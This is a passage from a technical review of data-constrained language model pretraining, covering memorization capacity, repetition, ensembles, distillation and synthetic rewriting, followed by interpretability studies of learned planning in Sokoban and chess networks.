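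To test the capacity explanation, we need to know how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits for each 64-token string. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings.

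Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits did not store data. The figure of 3.6 is also not universal. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 for invented facts, and Song and Ye found about 0.8 for random answers.

#### Separating memory from general knowledge

Memorization is harder to measure in ordinary text, because a model may predict a passage well without having stored it. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model trained on far more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model holds 150 bits about that particular passage, which they call unintended memorization. If the trained model needs 220 bits, the measured amount is zero.

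When the dataset fit within a model's capacity, the model memorized it. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached that capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. With the largest datasets, from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, models could complete training passages no more often than new ones, so this ability must have come from general prediction.

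Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without the capacity to store each passage has to reuse information across passages, which leads it to general patterns. The measurements show where the shift to general patterns occurs but don't establish that limited capacity caused it. In small networks, learning speed predicted grokking better than storage capacity did.

#### Is capacity the bottleneck?

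The figure of 3.6 bits also casts doubt on the simplest version of Hernandez and colleagues' explanation. At that figure, Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model could store about 1.2 billion bits. The most harmful subset had 4.5 million tokens. At that model's loss, each token would take about 4.3 bits to store, so the whole subset would take about 20 million bits, less than 2 percent of the model's capacity. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for Hernandez and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model.

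But these are percentages of what a model can store after very long training on nothing else. Usable capacity can be much smaller when the model also trains on other text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text. If capacity is the bottleneck, the limit is probably this smaller usable capacity.

Two lines of work on verbatim memorization support the idea of competition within shared weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* traces how each training update affected particular passages in the Pythia models. Updates from other text and from weight decay tended to counteract memorization of passages with many copies, which suggests that repetition keeps restoring what the rest of training erases. *Position* cites experiments, which swapped internal signals between models, indicating that verbatim memorization requires substantial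 repetition and relies on a model's general language ability, so memorized passages can't be traced to specific weights alone and aren't stored separately from general skills.

### Damage to copying and induction heads

A higher loss doesn't show which abilities a model has lost. Hernandez and colleagues tested the model's ability to copy from earlier in the input because researchers already knew a good deal about the circuit responsible for it.

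The circuit is the induction head, which Gibson and colleagues also found in their Markov chain networks. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An attention head in an earlier layer marks "ley" as following "urs". When "D", "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the marked "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls these operations prefix matching and copying. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the identity of the attended token has almost no influence on where the head attends. The procedure therefore works for names that never appeared in training, and even for random tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which disabling these heads in small models weakened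 learning from the input, and notes that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

#### Measuring the damage

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times in the input. They tested prefix matching with repeated sequences of random tokens, measuring how strongly attention heads focused on the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. They expressed each result as an effective model size, which is the size of a model trained only on unrepeated text that would do equally well.

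| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on new text | At most 1.15 times |
| Prefix matching | 1.47 times on average |
| Copying the paragraph | Up to 3 times |

These results are for training with 3 percent repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats. In two-layer models trained with 50 percent repeated data, the damage was worse. Normally each further copy of the paragraph makes the next easier to predict, but at the worst point the loss didn't fall at all from one copy to the next.

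The same effect appears in predictions of individual words. A two-layer model trained on fresh text gave the token "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish" a probability of 68 percent. The model trained with repeated data gave it 0.4 percent, although the name "Dursley" had already appeared several times in the paragraph.

A model damaged by repeated text soon forgot the repeated passages when the researchers trained it further on Python code, but it still did worse than a model trained on code from scratch.

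Of the repetition experiments, this one comes closest to identifying a mechanism, because it connects a change in the data to a known circuit as well as to the loss. Hernandez and colleagues tried to determine whether the induction heads had become less active or other heads were interfering with them, and found no clear evidence for either. They observed that memorization and damage to the heads occur together, but did not show that the memorized text took over the heads' weights.

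#### Repetition that helps copying

Other studies associate repetition with the formation of induction heads, which seems to contradict this result. The difference is probably due to where the copies appear. If a sentence occurs twice within one input, the model can predict the second occurrence by copying the first, so training reinforces copying. But when a document recurs millions of tokens later, the first copy is no longer in the input, and the model can use only what its weights have stored.

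*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) inserts copies of earlier sentences into the same input to improve a model's recall. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Murfet on a language model with 3 million parameters. By changing how much certain tokens counted in training, they could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. This is direct evidence that the training data control whether induction heads form, though the experiment didn't involve repeated documents.

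Narrow data made networks rely more on stored content and less on a procedure that works on new content, both when documents were replayed and in the in-context learning experiments. In those experiments, networks trained on few tasks came to use stored tables instead of the examples in the input. Neither result is evidence about search, because an induction head looks up one earlier match and copies it without comparing alternatives.

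### Near-duplicates that act as repeats

All these experiments used exact copies, but documents can also express the same content in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that such documents act more like duplicates as models improve, so the number of unique tokens in a dataset depends partly on the model.

One experiment compared the gradients from each of 1,000 web documents with the gradients from an altered or translated version of the same document. If the two gradients point in the same direction, training on either version changes the weights in a similar way. In weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In stronger models, a document and its translation produced more similar gradients than two unrelated English documents.

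Let ρ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from a document's meaning. Under simplifying assumptions, n documents that express K distinct meanings provide about as much independent training signal as

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

documents would if none of them overlapped. For 200 million documents with 100 million meanings, n_eff is about 167 million for a model with ρ = 0.1 and 100 million for one with ρ = 0.5. The stronger model gets less independent signal from the same collection.

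Larger collections also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million documents from an already deduplicated collection. The similarity between each document and its closest neighbour rose at a steady, predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a collection of synthetic text, the acceleration began at about a tenth of that size.

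The gradient comparison is evidence about how training works, but it doesn't show harm. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to recognize near-duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. With a limited pool of documents, small models followed the usual scaling trend, while larger ones fell increasingly behind it. A developer who tested only small models would have missed the problem.

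Real near-duplicates are probably less harmful than exact copies, but they can also be less useful than their shared meaning suggests. A document and its translation can push the weights in similar directions and still leave the model largely unable to use a fact from one language in the other, as happened with Gaber and colleagues' bilingual models. U is a simple count when the repeats are exact, but nobody has yet measured how much of each new paraphrase, translation or synthetic text should count towards it.

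## Spending compute to make up for missing text

Repeating a small collection of text eventually stops helping. A developer with compute left over can instead penalize large weights more heavily, combine several models, corrupt the text differently on every pass, or have a model write new versions of the text.

Kim and colleagues tested how well such methods work with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Tuning only the number of epochs and the model size brought the loss down to about 3.75. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

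### Stronger weight decay

Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. The best values in these experiments were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for 600 million and 1.4 billion, about 30 times the usual strength. With this tuning, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the size of the model roughly halves the first term, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model.

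Such strong decay discourages the network from storing details of individual documents, probably because it quickly shrinks weights that gradients don't renew. In AdamW, the optimizer used here, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay strength. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a strength of 3.2, a weight that no gradient renews halves in about 220 steps, compared with about 6,900 at the usual strength. A pattern found throughout the text keeps renewing the weights it depends on, while a detail found in only one document does so just once per epoch.

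### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are combined. Kim and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same text, varying only the starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged their logits. With K models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached a limit of 3.34 as K grew, and the excess over that limit shrank as 1/K. One such model had a loss of 3.57, so the loss should be about 3.46 for two models and 3.42 for three, which is lower than the estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

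#### Why overfitted members do best

The best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27, even though each member was more overfitted.

Averaging the predictions of several models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a carefully regularized model has 3 units of error that every such model shares and 1 unit that varies from model to model. An overfitted model has 2 shared units, because it has extracted more from the text, and 3 that vary. If the varying errors are independent, averaging K models divides the varying part by K. A single regularized model has less total error than a single overfitted one, 4 units compared with 5. With two models each, the ensembles tie at 3.5 units. With eight, the overfitted ensemble has less error, about 2.4 units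 compared with 3.1.

*Post-Hoc Reversal* reports a similar effect outside language modelling. On a set of satellite images, choosing models by their performance after averaging, rather than by their individual performance, cut the test error by more than 3 percentage points.

#### What each member learns

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage of ensembles with the "multi-view" theory, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published in 2023. Suppose a classifier can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most pictures show all three. A network that happens to learn wheels first soon classifies most training pictures correctly, which leaves little gradient for learning the other features. It can memorize the few pictures in which the wheels are hidden. Another network, starting from different weights, may learn headlights first. An ensemble of the two can recognize cars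 that one of them alone would miss.

*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* proposes instead that ensembling and regularization help by removing noise that training adds to the weights. If so, the members of an ensemble could all have learned the same features, with different random errors. Kim and colleagues found that varying either the starting weights or the order of the text gave most of the benefit, which is compatible with both explanations. To decide between them, researchers would have to examine which features each member uses.

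#### How much data the compute replaced

Using larger members as well as more of them lowered the estimated loss limit to 3.17. Kim and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. It would need 2.29 times as much to match a single, infinitely large model with tuned weight decay.

Both figures describe models that nobody can train, and the 5.17 comes from fitting one curve to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times the data. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their tuning rule implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would assign to 200 million tokens. The gain in data efficiency was similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried.

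The method also helped with scarce mathematical text. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. Under the original settings, it averaged 30.6 percent on three mathematics tests. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised this to 35.8 percent, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6 percent. A single model trained on all 73 billion available tokens under the original settings scored 39.2 percent.

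### Distillation

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times the compute of one model per answer. Distillation avoids this by training a single model (the student) to imitate another model or an ensemble (the teacher). Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, mixed it with the real text, and trained a student of 300 million parameters on the mixture. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of the student's size, with a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the ordinary model.

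A single model could also teach a new model of its own size. In this self-distillation experiment, the student outperformed its teacher and about matched the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large model. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, self-distillation is implicitly an ensemble of two models, because the student learns its own features from the real data and the teacher's features from the generated data.

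The student's results show that a 300-million-parameter model had room for a much better solution than ordinary training found from the same 200 million tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.57 because it failed to find that solution, not because the model was too small.

### Corrupting the text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead hides a random share of the tokens and predicts them from those that remain on either side. A ten-token sentence gives an autoregressive model the same ten predictions in every epoch, whereas a masked diffusion model can hide one or more of its tokens in 1,023 different ways.

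*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models did better near the Chinchilla budget but began to overfit with further passes over the data, and that diffusion models overtook them above a certain amount of compute. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the same crossover when training on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. They attribute it to diffusion models predicting tokens in any order, using more computation per token, and constantly training on new corruptions of the text. In their experiments, adding noise to an autoregressive model's inputs or weights helped but didn't close the gap.

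*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this and attributes most of the benefit to randomly removing tokens. Autoregressive models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay.

The clearest test comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained both kinds of model, with 257 million parameters, on 100 million unique tokens:

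| Model | Loss with usual weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column doesn't show which kind of model has the lower loss. Most of the advantage reported for diffusion seems to have come from comparing it with autoregressive models that had too little regularization.

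#### Masked inputs for ordinary models

Xu and colleagues then tested whether corruption adds anything to strong weight decay. Their method, masked-input regularization, trains an autoregressive model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden:

total loss = loss on x + λ × loss on masked x

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The gain in validation loss grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that it was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text.

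In a simplified model used to explain this, each passage contains clues that generalize and accidental clues that identify only that passage. Suppose a training sentence begins with a rare surname. A network can memorize the words that follow the surname and predict the sentence correctly without using grammar. If the surname is often hidden, that clue becomes unreliable, so the network has to rely more on grammar.

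The predictions that improved the most are consistent with this explanation. The correct token was often a common word such as "and" or "of", but the preceding text was unusual, with rare names, mixed scripts or broken words.

#### Fresh text on other subjects

Unrelated text can also act as a regularizer when only one kind of text is scarce. Sedova, Seto and colleagues mixed limited German text with fresh English text in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), and ran similar tests with other languages, mathematics and high-quality web pages. Across more than 2,000 runs, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner, but reached lower losses before they did.

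They also found that a developer can filter text too strictly. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that drew the scarce portion of its training text from the best 1 percent of web pages had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for a model that drew it from the best 10 percent.

### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in which every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest validation loss wins. On the track with minimal limits on compute, the records show what several of these methods add:

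| Entry | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| One model with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 3.402 |
| Eight such models | 3.264 |
| Eight models with a better network design | 3.185 |
| The same, with each member trained 1.5 times as long | 3.166 |
| Each member also trained to imitate the previous one | 3.126 |
| Larger ensemble with further changes, April 2026 | 3.001 |

The fourth entry is more evidence that long training suits ensemble members. But single models also improved during the contest. Among entries limited to one hour of training, the loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195, below that of the first ensemble of eight. Since entrants keep whatever lowers the loss on the same validation text, a little of this progress may not carry over to other text.

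In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion total parameters, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. Each network in the ensemble ran layers 15 to 24 several times in a row with the same weights. This looping increases the compute per answer without adding parameters.

#### Many snapshots from one run

Training every ensemble member from scratch wastes compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) collected many members from each training run. They raised the learning rate and lowered it again every two epochs, saving a snapshot at each low point. Each new snapshot learned from both the real text and the previous snapshot's full predicted probabilities.

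With 256 epochs in total, this method gave a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independent models. Without the imitation of earlier snapshots, the loss was 3.028. A run of 960 epochs reached 2.987. The contest's reference model would need an estimated 12.9 times as much text to reach that loss.

Testing combinations on held-out text determined how much weight each snapshot received. Only two of the eight snapshots with the most weight were also among the eight with the lowest individual losses. The others were useful because they made different mistakes.

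Ensembles are a poor choice when compute is scarce. With a budget of four epochs, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.365 from one model trained for all four, 3.501 from two models trained for two each, and 3.687 from four models trained for one each. Adding models helps only once a single model has stopped improving.

#### What the extra compute does

The methods use extra compute in different ways:

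| Method | Main effect | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Discourages storing details | Unchanged for a model of the same size |
| Masked inputs | Multiplies views of the text and makes accidental clues unreliable | Unchanged |
| Ensemble | Adds capacity and cancels errors that members don't share | Multiplied by the number of members |
| Distillation | Trains one model on the combined predictions of several | That of the student |
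| Looped layers | Adds processing steps without adding weights | Higher |

With ensembles, a better solution may not have to store less. The best ensembles contain members that have memorized more than the best single model has, and averaging the members' predictions limits the harm this memorization does on new text.

### Rewriting documents

Compute can also produce more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times as a Wikipedia article. Training on the originals and rewrites together lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much real text.

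Joining each document and all its rewrites into one long "megadocument" raised the figure to 1.64. The best result, 1.80, came from splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next.

Rewriting seems to provide a gain that ensembling alone doesn't. Self-distillation left the estimated limit for an ensemble almost unchanged (3.32 instead of 3.31), while all three kinds of rewriting lowered it by at least 0.12. However, the rewriting model had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may have come from outside knowledge.

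#### A rewriter with no outside library

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training the rewriter on the same 5 billion tokens as the final model. The two models were the same size, and the rewriter made only one pass over the text. They then trained it to follow rewriting instructions, using 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten.

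At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best model trained on original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent with three epochs' worth of compute to 71 percent with 24. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but helped with general questions only at budgets above six epochs' worth.

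The accounting includes the cost of writing the new text:

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

Here R is the share of rewritten tokens and N_r is the size of the rewriter. The rewriter reads each original and writes the new version. If it is the same size as the model being trained and half the tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds a third to the training compute. The formula leaves out the compute for training the rewriter, which is as much as one more epoch takes. For a related method, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that generation, including the generator's training, takes 27 percent of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 percent for one with 1.1 billion.

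#### How much of the mixture should be synthetic

When real text is plentiful, the best share of rewritten text is smaller. Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from an outside model with 1.7 billion parameters. They found that, for general text, the best share rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 percent at 10^22. They confirmed the 32 percent figure by training models with 22 billion parameters on four different mixtures.

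They compare their results with those of Kang and colleagues, who trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). The best mixtures in that study contained about 30 percent rephrased text, and models trained only on rephrased text did worse than models trained on natural text. Qin and colleagues (2026) had predicted, from models of up to 600 million parameters, that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion. The 22-billion-parameter model contradicts this prediction, since rewrites lowered its loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte.

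### Learnable structure without new observations

A rewriter that has learned only from the text it rewrites can't add information about the source of that text, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A reader with unlimited compute would therefore gain nothing from the rewrites.

Rewriting a document can make the facts it implies easier for a network to learn with limited compute. Suppose a document says that a company opened in 1911 and closed after 48 years. A rewrite might include the question "When did the company close?" and the answer "1959". The original already implied that year, but a network can now learn it without doing the sum. In the terms of Finzi and colleagues, the computation spent on rewriting has increased the data's epiplexity, or extractable structure.

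Text order can have the same kind of effect. In the megadocuments, placing the original after its rewrites worked slightly better than placing it before them. Kim and colleagues suspect that reconstructing a detailed document from less detailed summaries is a harder and more useful exercise than summarizing it.

Rewriting also relies on the developer's assumptions, since asking for a document to be rewritten as a tutorial implies that its content should stay the same when its form changes. Creating extra maze examples can involve similar assumptions. Given one solved maze, a program could work out the route to the exit from every other open cell. This would give the network many more examples of path-finding without another maze layout, but every route would still end in the top right corner. A program that also moved the exit would add the developer's knowledge that the goal is the exit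 rather than the corner.

Self-play and generated textbooks differ in where the additional information comes from. In self-play, a program such as AlphaZero plays games against itself and the rules determine who won, so every game adds a reliable result. A generated textbook has no such check and may not be based on a source document. Its content comes from what the generator has already learned, so it is closer to distillation.

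### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation learns from text produced by the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. If a word has a probability of one in 10,000 and a model generates 10,000 words, there is a 37 percent chance that the word never appears. A model trained only on that sample would then have no examples of the word to learn from.

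Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can limit the damage by keeping the real data and adding the generated data to it. Estimating an average illustrates the difference. Suppose each generation draws n numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², centred on the previous generation's estimate.

If every new sample replaces the last, each generation adds an independent error with variance σ²/n. After k generations the total is kσ²/n, which grows without limit. If the samples accumulate, the k-th one makes up only 1/k of the pool, so it adds just σ²/(nk²). The total is then

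(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error variance about 60 times as large as keeping it.

The language model experiments support the reply. Kim and colleagues credit the real text in the mixture for the success of self-distillation. In Mandal and colleagues' main experiment, each run had 64 training cycles, and after the first few, every snapshot learned from both its predecessor and the real text. The ensemble still improved, although individual snapshots got worse in very long runs. These results don't cover a web that gradually fills with machine-written text, where a developer may not know which documents are real.

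### What the generator can't write

A student can outperform its generator. The 22-billion-parameter model trained with 32 percent rewrites predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Four rows from Roberts and colleagues' comparison show where the gains came from, in bits per byte:

| Test text | Real text only | 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
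|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The rewrites made almost no difference on general web pages. Programming languages alone accounted for a third of the average improvement. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code and the real text contained little, so the student was partly learning what the rewriter had learned from other data.

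The reverse problem arises when the generator leaves something out. One term in Roberts and colleagues' formula for the loss depends on

log(1/(1 − R + ρR))

where ρ can be read as how often the rewrites contain a pattern, relative to real text. If the rewrites contain it a hundredth as often, ρ is 0.01. With 30 percent rewrites the pattern is still 70 percent as common as before, and encoding it takes about half a bit more. With rewrites alone, it takes 6.6 bits more. A moderate share of real text therefore protects the student from most of a generator's omissions.

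Mixing real text with generated text doesn't protect against every fault. If the generator repeats a false claim in all 32 rewrites of a document, the student trains on it 32 more times. Errors about subjects that the real text barely covers are worse, because few real documents contradict them. Generated text can also pass on a teacher's traits, which the section on alignment covers.

### What a lower loss leaves open

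Held-out loss is an average over many predictions, so it can change only slightly even when many individual predictions change a lot. When Xu and colleagues added masked inputs to training, the loss of their largest model fell by only 0.03. But loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6 percent of the tokens and rose by at least 1 on 5.4 percent.

Held-out text also comes from the same source as the training text, so the loss on it can't distinguish the maze network that searches for the green square from the one that searches for the corner. Stronger weight decay, a larger ensemble or more rewrites could improve both networks without favouring either.

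Q Labs speculates that large models strongly prefer simple solutions and that regularization amplifies this preference. The contest results are compatible with this but don't test it. Abudy and colleagues found in their experiments that a penalty on large weights can move a network away from the shortest program. An ensemble averages its members' predictions without evaluating and rejecting any, so it isn't a search.

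Looped layers are more relevant to the argument about search, because a looped network stores a repeated step only once. Search therefore regains much of the advantage in length that it loses in a standard network, where each repetition is stored separately. In the one-hour track, repeating six layers near the end of training was one of two changes that together lowered the loss from 3.295 to 3.278. The networks may have used the extra steps to compare alternatives, or only to refine a direct prediction.

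Researchers would learn more from tests of specific abilities, such as Hernandez and colleagues' copying tests, than from another small improvement in loss. They could run these tests on two models trained on the same scarce text, one with the usual weight decay and one with 30 times as much. If the second model copied new names much better, strong regularization would have preserved a general procedure as well as lowering the loss.

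## Looking for search inside trained networks

To find out whether a network compared alternatives before answering, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A low loss or a correct answer can't show this. Most of this work uses games and puzzles because it is clear what a plan would look like in them.

### Tests for a plan

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a plan from the activations. For a list of activations g, a linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

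score_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights w_k on many examples. In a maze, the question might be which way the network will leave a particular cell. If a probe can answer that several moves ahead, the activations contain information about future moves.

Predicting a model's future outputs with a probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Researchers therefore also alter the activations that seem to hold the plan and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

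Another test gives the network extra computation before it acts, which lets a network that searches look further ahead but doesn't improve a stored answer. The test is weak on its own because extra computation can also help a network that is only refining a direct guess.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network that plays the game well. It has three layers, runs all of them three times before each move, and carries a memory with the same layout as the board from one move to the next. Training rewarded the network for pushing boxes onto targets and finishing levels, and penalized it slightly for every step. The network had no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure.

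In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind on 250 million moves. They then fitted probes to predict, for every square, which way the next box to leave it would go and from which side the player would next step onto it. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had computed these predictions itself. Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets, which grew over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked.

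For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to its memory of squares at the start of the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random weights.

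| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network also passed the test with extra computation. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves, it ran 15 more rounds of computation, its plan became more accurate and it solved more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gave such a network between 2 and 128 extra steps on larger levels, but for most sets of levels only the first two to four helped. In levels made of zigzag lanes, it could find the whole route on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger ones it only pushed boxes through some of the lanes.

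#### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the procedure in the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. A high value in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37.

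Small patterns of weights copy a high value to the next square in the channel's direction, so a route grows by a few squares per round. Weaker patterns let the route turn, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same patterns carry back along the route, erasing it and letting an alternative emerge. If two routes compete for one box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

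They also used what they had learned to help the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solve a 40 by 40 level. They did this by strengthening the route-extending patterns by a factor of 1.4. This is unusually good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

The procedure resembles the step-by-step search in the maze example. The Sokoban network runs only nine layers per move, but it reuses the same weights, works from both ends of the route and keeps its unfinished plan from one move to the next. It therefore avoids much of the waste that Vendrov objected to in running search on a fixed budget. It also carries memory between steps, which Hubinger and colleagues had listed as a condition that favours search.

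#### A mesa-optimizer with a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that takes actions, unlike a transformer that fits a line to the examples in its input. The network meets this definition of search because it generates routes towards a goal, rejects some and follows the one it selects.

They also argue that the network's internal values differ from the training reward. The reward falls with every step, but the values along a route don't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here. The evidence that the network searches is stronger than the evidence that it has its own objective, since it works backward from whatever squares the input marks as targets.

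#### When planning appears

The ability to plan forms early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million. The copies benefited reliably from extra computation only once probes could decode a good plan from them. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the wiring that makes routes compete was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, about 1 percent of the run. A much shorter run would probably still have produced a planner, though a weaker one.

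This design makes planning unusually easy to learn, because the network's memory is already laid out as a map of the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more common type of network, and in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Its network is a transformer that takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. During play, the network normally guides a separate tree search, and training teaches it to match that search's choices. The network could match them by looking ahead itself or by recognizing the kinds of moves the search tends to pick.

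In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a 15-layer version of the chess network Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the experiments. Jenner's team chose puzzles that the network solved but that were hard to judge without considering later moves. They altered each position slightly so that the network's output changed, then copied the activations of one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the square where the player's second move would land caused an unusually large drop in the probability the network gave to the correct first move. One attention head carried information from that square to the square of the first move. Probes could also predict the player's second move.

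*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for longer look-ahead. Probes still found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves, which seems to be close to the limit. In a set of 609 puzzles, disrupting the squares used by one line of play often made the network choose an alternative line. This suggests that the network evaluates several options, which is more like search than following a single line. The mechanism also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner's team had identified mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, and much less otherwise.

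#### Separate pathways for rival moves

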